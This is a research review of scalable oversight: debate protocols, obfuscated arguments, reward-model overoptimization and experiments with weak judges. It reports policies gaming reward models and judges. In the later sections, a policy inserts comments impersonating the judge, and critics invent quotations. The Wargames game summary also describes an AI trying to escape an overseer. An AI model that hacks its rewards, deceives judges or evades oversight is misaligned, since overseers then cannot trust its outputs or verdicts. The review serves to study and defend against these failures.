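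For an argument with d levels, the paper estimates that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, compared with qᵈ for random challenges. This is a large improvement if ρ is much smaller than q. But soundness is informative only if η is smaller than ρ^(−(d+1)), so the bound on Bob's own computation grows roughly as ρ^(2d). By that bound, Bob saves work over checking all qᵈ leaves only if ρ is below about √q. For ρ = 4, this requires more than 16 subclaims per round, and the factor 2^(3q) then exceeds 10¹⁵. Bob may need much less computation than this, and the paper leaves open what the minimum is.

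*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented an earlier version of the protocol. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error, which three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but said that it didn't solve her original examples. She pointed out that one can always avoid being fooled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. She had asked how to do this without also rejecting honest arguments, but proofs and other arguments where errors accumulate fail the stability test.

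Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is, and said he wanted more experiments with people and datasets designed to reveal obfuscation. Jacob Pfau was more positive, and thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would learn something important from the result that such arguments threaten only completeness. The 2026 paper defends the requirement by arguing that people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many uncertain judgments. For mathematics, it suggests having debaters write proofs that a computer can check and using prover-estimator debate for the rest.

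The 2025 post also reports that taking a majority vote can make honest arguments stable when enough independent evidence supports them. Five independent pieces of evidence that are each misleading 10% of the time give a wrong majority less than 1% of the time. If all five rely on the same faulty source, though, the majority can be wrong 10% of the time, and the judge cannot verify that the evidence is independent. The protocol's designers had already acknowledged this weakness, and *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines it. That post's author doesn't work on debate and had not had the analysis checked.

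Barnes thinks debaters might usually be able to find a short, stable argument for anything they know. She also hopes for a protocol that detects whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. With it, a judge could trust a long proof by debaters who understand the mathematics, while distrusting 1,000 claims about factors.

### Tests with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model debated answers to questions about long passages, and stronger commercial models judged the final subclaims. The researchers trained the estimator on the judges' labels every iteration and trained the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration.

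Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward stayed mostly negative while its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout. An eight-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 iterations and did no better.

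Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that small models are not the only cause. Their results don't separate these explanations well. A model that can't break a claim into relevant parts would fail under almost any debate protocol. The debates were also shallow and the labels noisy. The study included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. It does show that training can fail to reach a favourable equilibrium.

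Tests of ordinary debate have gone better, including the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found improvements on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Extra rounds helped where the debaters were overfitting to the judge. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports both more accurate proposals and judge hacking.

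These results are encouraging for debate as a way to catch errors that a critic can find, but they are much weaker evidence about errors that neither side can find. Irving said in 2025 that most oversight experiments since Barnes and Christiano's lacked the power to detect obfuscation.

### The same problem in amplification

In amplification, the human can break a question into subquestions that the model X can't answer, even though there is no opponent who might hide an error. This is the equivalent of an obfuscated argument, according to the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's post. A tree with such subquestions can reach a wrong answer and still look the same as a good tree that reaches the right one, and one can't always tell them apart without expanding the whole tree.

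Suppose the human wants to know whether a large number is prime and asks X whether the number has a factor in each of 1,000 ranges. X can't find factors, so it learns to always answer no. If half of the numbers are prime and half are products of two large primes, X is right on 99.95% of the subquestions. But the human always concludes that the number is prime, and is wrong half the time. A developer who checked a random sample of X's replies would probably find no errors.

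HCH would answer the same question correctly, because its tree would keep dividing the ranges until a person tested each possible factor. For a 617-digit number this tree is far too large to build, and X has no short way to predict the tree's answer from the wording of a subquestion. If the human instead asked X to carry out the steps of a primality test, X could answer each of them and the conclusion would be reliable. The choice of subquestions therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the replies, and a human who doesn't know what X can do may choose subquestions it can't answer reliably.

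The bound that Wies and colleagues proved for step-by-step training doesn't protect against obfuscated arguments. For a product of two primes, 1,000 replies with an average error rate of 0.1% have error rates that add up to one, so the bound allows the conclusion to be wrong every time.

### A perfect copy of a wrong verdict

A reward model can be trained to predict debate winners from the question and answer alone. If false answers come with obfuscated arguments of 1,000 steps and Bob challenges steps at random, the false answers win 99.9% of the time. True answers with honest arguments always win. If the reward model predicts these rates perfectly, it scores the false answers at 0.999 and the true ones at 1, so a policy gains only 0.001 in reward by giving a true answer.

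Giving the reward model the transcript as well doesn't fix this. In 999 of 1,000 debates about a false answer, the challenged step is true, and the judge correctly applies the rule that Alice wins if that step is true. The full-tree verdict V would reject the false answer because some challenge defeats it, but the debates almost never produce a label that rejects it.

The judge's rule can also determine the label when the debate doesn't establish whether the answer is true. If Alice wins unless Bob finds a flaw, false answers with obfuscated arguments get high scores, but if she loses whenever Bob says that a flaw must exist somewhere, true answers with long honest arguments get low ones. Prover-estimator debate makes the second kind of error. Its payoffs for an honest but unstable argument can be close to those for a lie, so a reward model trained on them would score the two answers almost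 the same.

The fault is in the teacher, not in any limit on the student. A network that gives every answer a score near 1 fits the labels in the first example almost perfectly, so a larger network or more training wouldn't make the scores a better guide to which answers are true. Better debaters correct the fault only if they can find the flaws, and even then Alice can choose a longer number to factor.

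A student's score might still be correct when its training labels are wrong. A pretrained network that can already test for primes could generalize from easier questions and reject Alice's claim. Barnes and Christiano suggest studying when developers can trust what models have learned from data, since debate can't verify it. A developer who relied on such a score would be trusting the network's pretraining rather than the debate.

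Replacing the human judge with a reward model adds another possible source of error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that a reward model trained on limited samples is likely to be a flawed oracle. In their protocol, Bob may find and point to the false step, but he still loses if the reward model accepts it. They leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on a limited set of questions, including ones a dishonest debater can seek out.

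## What happens when a policy is optimized against a bounded reward model

A reward model can be accurate on typical outputs and still train a policy badly, because training changes which outputs are typical. The policy shifts toward outputs that score highly, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

### Selecting for errors

Suppose one output in 10,000 is bad but gets the reward model's highest score. A developer who checks 100 random outputs has a 99% chance of missing the problem. The developer then uses *best-of-n sampling*, the simplest form of optimization, in which the policy writes n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. The chance of keeping an overrated output is

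1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If a reward model misjudges 1 in 10,000 of a policy's outputs, the chance that n samples include at least one misjudged output is about 1% for n = 100, 63% for n = 10,000 and 99% for n = 46,000. Best-of-n sampling can raise an output's probability to at most n times its original value, so an average-case guarantee still limits the error rate to n times its original value. At n = 10,000 that limit is 100%, so the guarantee is worthless.

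Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each and true quality 0.9 and 0.6, while the third has probability 0.02 and true quality 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If only the third output has that feature, at full strength, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly but gives the worst output the highest score.

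Idealized reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the reward model's score for that output, and a smaller λ means stronger optimization.

| Optimization | Probability of the worst output | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
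| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the policy mostly replaces the mediocre output with the good one. Once it has nearly stopped producing the mediocre output, it can raise its score only by replacing the good output with the overrated one. The average score rises throughout, so a developer watching only the score would think the policy was steadily improving. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls such reward model errors decision-dependent, because optimization changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

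### Measurements of overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimized policies against these proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

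They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8.2 when n is 10,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in gold score follows

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
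- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors overtake it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β with a gain of α²/4β, so for a given α, halving β doubles both the useful distance and the peak gain. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

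β fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters in the reward model. The larger policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one but did not overoptimize more, and its gold score peaked at about the same distance. The comparison included only two policy sizes.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores can't by itself explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality, however hard the policy optimizes.

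*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of overoptimization in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features like length, and correcting for length didn't remove the problem. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes overoptimization as persistent across training methods and model sizes. But optimizing against a reward model doesn't always make responses longer. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Nemotron-Cascade* that it made their models less verbose and improved their reasoning.

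### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons used to train its reward model. In their theoretical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the responses are relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain is at most

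σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log N). Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), increasing K further does not raise the bound. More data raises the bound slowly. If every response is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label data for proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy size, the best achievable gold score grew roughly linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so that result alone can't distinguish between them. M and √M fit much worse. The trend persisted when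 noise changed a third of the labels. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses in these tests and left training a policy to future work.

The fit is a little surprising, because the theory assumes that knowing the quality of one response doesn't help predict the quality of any other, while real reward models are useful only because they generalize. The theory also doesn't predict the fall in true reward seen in practice. The reward model in the theorem's lower bound scores each response by its average true reward given the data, so more optimization may stop helping but can't lower true reward on average. The fall in practice therefore requires the reward model to score unfamiliar outputs too high, and better calibration could prevent it even if the reward model learned nothing new about which responses are best.

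### Limiting drift and retraining

Developers often respond to overoptimization by penalizing the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy from moving far enough to exploit the reward model's rare errors, but it also keeps the policy from moving far toward rare outputs that really are better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping training early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

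A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the policy avoids rare errors. Suppose the starting policy produces a particular overrated output with probability 1 in 10,000. Best-of-6 sampling, which has a divergence of about 0.96, picks that output about six times in 10,000. Another policy with a divergence of 1 could produce it about 16% of the time if the relative probabilities of all other outputs stayed the same. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization. Limiting KL divergence therefore protects much better against a policy that improves broadly than against one that finds a specific error.

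Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs removes a different premise, that the reward model learned from outputs the policy no longer produces. Gao and colleagues estimate that k rounds of retraining, spaced evenly over a distance d, add

βd · log k

to the final gold score. Ten rounds add about 2.3βd and 100 rounds about 4.6βd, so each tenfold increase in rounds adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Every round needs fresh labels, which for debate means running new debates. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites 2025 work in which overoptimization persisted through repeated retraining. It also proposes a way to save some of the cost, by using a repaired reward model's scores to forecast how a policy would change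 before training on them.

### A procedure that finds a solver's errors

The overoptimization experiments concern particular networks, but a theorem from complexity theory covers every efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem. *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) considers an algorithm B meant to solve SAT, the problem of whether a formula can be satisfied. Suppose B runs in time nᵃ on formulas of length n. If P ≠ NP, there is a procedure R that takes n, a and B's code and outputs at most three formulas. For infinitely many n, B is wrong about at least one of them. R runs in time n^(d·a²) for some constant d, and its formulas have length n or a fixed polynomial in nᵃ.

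R uses B to search for B's mistakes. It first turns B into a program S that looks for a satisfying assignment by setting one variable at a time, as in the proof of the Karp–Lipton theorem. If B accepts a formula but rejects it with the next variable set to either value, B's answers are inconsistent, and at least one of the three is wrong. Otherwise S continues with a version that B accepts. When every variable has a value, S checks the assignment, so it never reports a solution to a formula that has none.

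Since S runs in polynomial time and P ≠ NP, it must miss some satisfiable formulas. R writes a new formula φ that is satisfiable exactly when S misses one of length n. This is possible because a missed formula and its satisfying assignment are quick to check. R then runs S on φ, with three possible results:

- B contradicts itself, and R outputs the formulas involved.
- B rejects φ. If S does miss a formula of length n, this is a mistake, and R outputs φ.
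- S solves φ, which reveals a formula x that S misses. R runs S on x, and B either rejects x, which is a mistake, or contradicts itself.

If NP is hard in the worst case, then for any polynomial-time SAT solver there is an efficiently samplable distribution of formulas on which it errs at least a sixth of the time, at infinitely many input lengths. Vereshchagin, in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, later raised the guaranteed error rate for randomized solvers to nearly a third. These results are weaker than average-case hardness, which requires a single distribution that is hard for every solver. Here the distribution depends on the solver, as a trained policy's outputs depend on its reward model. Gutfreund and colleagues conclude that, under the same assumption, heuristics for NP-hard problems will always be tied to specific distributions.

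*Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to PSPACE. If P ≠ PSPACE, an efficient procedure can find errors in any polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem, provided that inputs can be lengthened without changing their answers. Computing the full-tree verdict V for a judge who evaluates formulas is such a problem. *Non-uniform Hardness for NP via Black-Box Adversaries* (Atserias, 2005) proves a version for small circuits, the closest theoretical counterpart of a fixed network, assuming that SAT has no small circuits. Its randomized procedure only needs to query the circuit, not inspect it, much as a policy in reinforcement learning receives only scores.

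### How far the theorem applies to a trained policy

The theorem shows that an efficient search for errors exists, but training may not perform that search. R translates its target's whole computation into a formula, and there is no evidence that gradient descent would discover this method. Gradient descent often fails to learn much simpler functions, such as the parity of the bits at a secret set of positions.

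R also needs far more time than the solver. When a is 3 and n is 100, the solver takes a million steps and R takes 10¹⁸, even if d is 1. This difference may matter less than it seems, because a training run also takes vastly more computation than computing a single score. A more serious limitation is that the theorem guarantees errors at infinitely many input lengths, but these may all fall outside the limited range a deployed reward model accepts.

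A policy also has less freedom than R, since it usually chooses only an answer to someone else's question, while R chooses the whole input. A policy gains only when the reward model accepts something it should reject, but the error R finds may be a satisfiable formula that the solver wrongly rejects.

The theorem is still a good reason not to expect a reward model for hard verdicts to be reliable on whatever outputs an efficient search might produce. It also applies after retraining, because the retrained model is another efficient algorithm with its own errors.

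Penalizing outputs that are hard to judge is a stronger response to the theorem. A reward model could give a low score whenever it is unsure. If it never accepted a wrong answer, a search for its failures would find only correct answers that it had scored low. This would remove the premise that the policy can earn reward from outputs the model can't evaluate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of its statistical foundations, describes methods that penalize regions where the reward estimate is less trustworthy.

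Penalizing outputs for uncertainty also penalizes correct answers that are hard to judge, which are the answers debate and amplification are meant to help with. It also requires the reward model to estimate its own uncertainty. Developers can train several reward models and penalize outputs on which they disagree, but models trained on similar data may all overrate the same output. Even R can't identify which of its formulas exposes an error, and Chen and colleagues point out that procedures for finding errors on PSPACE-complete problems presumably can't check their own results.

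### Hard verdicts and ordinary mistakes

A policy might exploit a reward model by producing outputs whose true verdict takes too much computation to find, or by exploiting a mistake that almost any careful reader would notice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, a mistake that can be explained without any result about PSPACE. But a policy that answers prime-counting questions with numbers close to the logarithmic integral exploits a computational limit, because a fast scorer can't tell which nearby number is exact.

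The published scaling laws concern ordinary mistakes almost by construction. The gold standard is a network with 6 or 70 billion parameters, so a network of that size can compute every "true" verdict in one pass. A proxy with 3 million parameters may be too small to match it, but a moderately larger network can. These experiments could not have found a policy that seeks out computationally hard verdicts, so their results are not evidence for or against this behavior.

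A developer could tell the two failures apart by changing one property of an output at a time. If removing an apology lowers the score without changing the answer, the reward model has made an ordinary mistake. If the reward model overrates answers more often as the numbers in the question get larger, while the wording stays the same, computational difficulty is a better explanation. Retraining also helps distinguish them, because a few hundred corrected examples may teach a model to ignore apologies, but corrected prime counts won't teach it to count primes below new limits. Using a larger reward model is a weaker test because it can reduce both kinds of error on small problems.

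These tests need questions with known answers. Gutfreund and colleagues discuss a procedure, called a "dream-breaker", that outputs a formula the solver gets wrong and an assignment that satisfies it, so anyone can confirm the error. Such procedures exist if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Products of two known primes, which debaters could use to expose bluffing, would also work. But performance on artificial questions may not predict performance on questions about software or economics, where nobody knows how to adjust the difficulty so precisely.

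The reward model's ordinary mistakes are probably the more immediate concern. Training finds them more easily, and it doesn't push a policy toward hard problems when an apology or a longer answer gets the same reward. As developers correct these mistakes, hard verdicts may make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Gao and colleagues expected their policies to be too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for policies that can.

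*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that a policy's internal activations differ markedly between overoptimized and normal responses, and proposed giving the reward model this information during training. That could help with recurring patterns like apologies, but it seems less likely to help with hard verdicts unless the policy represents whether its answer is correct.

### Running the full protocol on a random sample

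Developers can also run a real debate on a small random share of the policy's outputs during training. Christiano and colleagues trained a model to imitate an expert by consulting the expert on only a sample of questions. This took tens of thousands of examples instead of the tens of millions needed to learn the tasks directly from correct answers. A developer could also use a sample to correct a reward model's scores.

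Suppose the reward model gives an output the score s, and a debate would give it the verdict v. With probability f, the developer runs the debate and pays the policy

s + (v − s)/f,

and otherwise pays s. The average payment is exactly v, so overrated outputs earn nothing extra on average, however the policy's outputs change. This removes the premise that the policy's reward depends only on the cheap scores. The policy can't behave well only when someone is checking, provided the developer chooses which outputs to debate after the policy has written them.

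Running fewer debates makes the rewards much noisier. With f = 1%, an output that scores 1 but should score 0 usually receives a reward of 1 and occasionally receives −99. The standard deviation is about 10, so estimating the average reward to within about 0.1 takes around 10,000 such outputs, about 100 of which are debated. A more accurate reward model reduces the noise, because the corrections are smaller.

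Random checks work best when optimization has made an error common. If a policy produces an overrated output 63% of the time, three debates have a 95% chance of including one. If it does so once in 10,000 outputs, reaching the same chance takes about 30,000 debates, so a small number of checks would probably miss a rare output that could do serious harm. The method also assumes that the debate gives the right verdict. If an obfuscated argument wins, the correction will reward the false answer too.

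## Experiments with small judges overseeing stronger models

Checking a reward model against real debates helps only if the debates usually end with the right verdict. Researchers have tested this on questions with known answers, by giving a weak judge help from stronger models and counting how often the judge is right. The judge may be weak because it can't see a document that the debaters can read, is bad at the task, or has too little computation to work through the problem. A judge without the document may need only the right quotation, so its success is weak evidence about a reward model that has the whole question but can't do the computation needed to answer it.

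### Judges that cannot see the evidence

In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, letting debaters choose the six pixels that the judge saw raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Much of the gain came from making the dishonest debater commit to one false label at the start. Without this commitment, when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest debater, accuracy reached only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

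Irving and colleagues wanted to model debaters that think better than the judge, but most AI systems of the time were weaker than people, so they used debaters that knew more than the judge instead. An ordinary small network can recognize nearly all of the handwritten digits in their experiment from the full image, so the judge was limited by how few pixels it saw, not by its computing power.

Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with language models in 2024. Their debaters could read a long story, while the judge saw only a question about it and the debaters' arguments and quotes. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had no help.

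Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a comparison with human debaters, including about half of New York University's debate team. The adviser had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges who couldn't see the story under discussion did significantly better with debate.

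Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images, with a strong Gemini model debating and mostly weaker models judging. Debate beat consultancy when advisers had to defend an assigned answer. Debate also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone on reading questions where the passage was hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on reading questions also shrinks when judges can see the passage, so some of it comes from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. They add that consultancy can be an artificially weak baseline when an adviser has to defend an answer it wouldn't choose.

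### Oversight across capability gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change as its opponent becomes more capable. Language models played four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. Each model had a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots, and a separate rating for each role in each game. If the opponent's rating in a game is E_H and the overseer's is E_G, the overseer wins with probability

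1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points lower in the game therefore wins one time in eleven. A 400-point gap in *general* rating may produce a larger or smaller gap in the game, depending on how much general ability helps in each role. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat below some minimum general ability, then rises in a straight line and levels off. They checked this on a variant of Nim in which players take turns raising a count by one to four, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win. The models' ratings followed the expected shape, levelling off once models found the best strategy.

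| Game | Overseer's task | What the overseer lacks | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds | Knowledge, including any source article | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | The players' secret roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Skill at reading code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The AI's plans | 9.4% |

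These rates come from lines fitted to the results. The rates also allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step must succeed.

At this gap, the estimated success rate for debate is barely better than guessing. It is far higher than the rates for the other games, but a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. More encouragingly, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, neither role improved much with ability. Engels and colleagues prompted the debaters but did not train them against the judge, so these results don't show what happens once debaters learn the judge's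 weaknesses.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to a test of computation, because the overseer sees the whole program except the comments. Finding an input that triggers a hidden fault can in principle require an enormous search, but the faults in these games were often obvious to people. Stronger attackers succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The game therefore mostly tested ordinary skill at reading code.

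*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring how much better an agent scores for telling the truth than for deceiving, instead of the judge's accuracy relative to consultancy, which it argues is the wrong measure for alignment. The proposed measure is closer to what a reward model must provide, because a policy learns from the difference between the rewards for two answers. A judge can become more accurate on average while still scoring one kind of lie as highly as the truth.

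### Judges that can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues gave judges the full problem and a proposed answer. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about finding the rule that turns one colored grid into another. In consultancy, the model that proposed an answer also defended it. In debate, a critic from the same model began by agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. The table's last column gives debate's effect on the judge's macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong answers so that a judge can't do well by approving everything.

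| Problems | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
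| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could be due to chance. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairings benefited, since Qwen3.5-35B was further ahead of its judge than Qwen3.5-122B was. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts with consultancy but only 16–31% with debate. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can support this explanation but can't establish it.

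Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right answers as before. Approving fewer wrong answers is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it. Adding a second adviser did not close the gap on programming problems, so the critic's benefit did not come only from extra computation.

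These judges had all the information they needed. Gemini 3 Flash benefited from a critic even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself. But a rule that is hard to find can be easy to apply to a grid, so the judge's task is more like checking the short proof in an NP problem than following a deep tree of arguments and replies.

A more capable checker doesn't always detect more errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well a checker's disagreement with another model's answer reveals mistakes. On TriviaQA, detection improved as the checker's capability advantage grew, with a correlation of 0.63. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the correlations were 0.12 and −0.22, neither distinguishable from zero. The trivia result probably reflects missing knowledge again, because a stronger model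 has more facts to check against.

### Training a policy against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues (August 2026) trained a policy against a weaker judge on competition-style mathematics. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

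| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the known answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at one problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy lasted. Without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

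Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A careful reader would notice these tricks, so they are ordinary judge mistakes rather than verdicts that take too much computation. In runs on a fifth of the data, the policy's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill. The researchers suggest that one trick may work on almost any question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics.

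Adding a critic created new problems. To stop critics from winning by writing more, the researchers capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in the main runs. All three limits gave similar peak accuracy, but they left critics little room to explain a subtle error. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. In a separate test, the researchers used known answers to train a critic to persuade the judge of the truth. This critic improved slowly, although one trained only to label solutions learned to do so fairly well. A model can therefore recognise the right verdict and still have trouble getting the judge to accept it.

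It isn't settled whether *judge hacking*, in which a policy learns to win approval without being right, depends on the judge's ability or on how much more capable the policy is. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares the two explanations, but the judges in its main experiments were 1 to 16 times as large as the policy. Another experiment used a judge smaller than the policy, but the two solved grade-school problems about equally well. The paper therefore provides little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the policy they score.

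*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that larger or more varied judges will not fix the problem when checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one. It recommends that the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's, which can stop a persuasive solution from misleading a judge that can solve the task. A judge that can't solve the task has no reliable answer of its own to compare with the policy's, so the paper suggests letting judges run checks with outside tools. Its experiments had no opposing critic, and it describes debate as a separate remedy.

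*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and that consulting more judges can increase errors if the judges share a blind spot. For example, if each judge has an independent 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of three judges accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. Because a judge's error rate depends on the model it judges, developers would need to measure it again whenever they change that model.

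### Limiting the judge's computation

Kenton and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing a computational limit. They turned off the judge's written reasoning and kept its visible response under 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Written steps let a transformer do more consecutive computation, so this change limited what the judge could work out, even though it still had the full question and solution.

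The weakened judge's verdicts stayed accurate longest when it read a solution, a critique and a rebuttal. They deteriorated faster without the rebuttal, and faster still without the critique as well. When the weakened judge read all three, the policy became nearly as accurate as it did under the normal judge with a critique but no rebuttal. Preliminary tests had found no benefit from giving the normal judge a rebuttal. Extra rounds may therefore partly compensate for a judge's limited computation.

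The debates were less reassuring. Critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and solvers responded with accusations and text in capital letters. Still, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details after a rebuttal. The experiment supports using rebuttals, but it weakened the judge in only one way, allowed at most three turns, and did not vary how much computation each problem needed, so it does not show how far the benefit extends.

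In related 2026 work on training debaters, described by Kenton and colleagues, researchers limited the policy's private reasoning to 768 tokens because the policy could already solve most of the problems. This left it room to improve, but constrained the policy's computation rather than the judge's.

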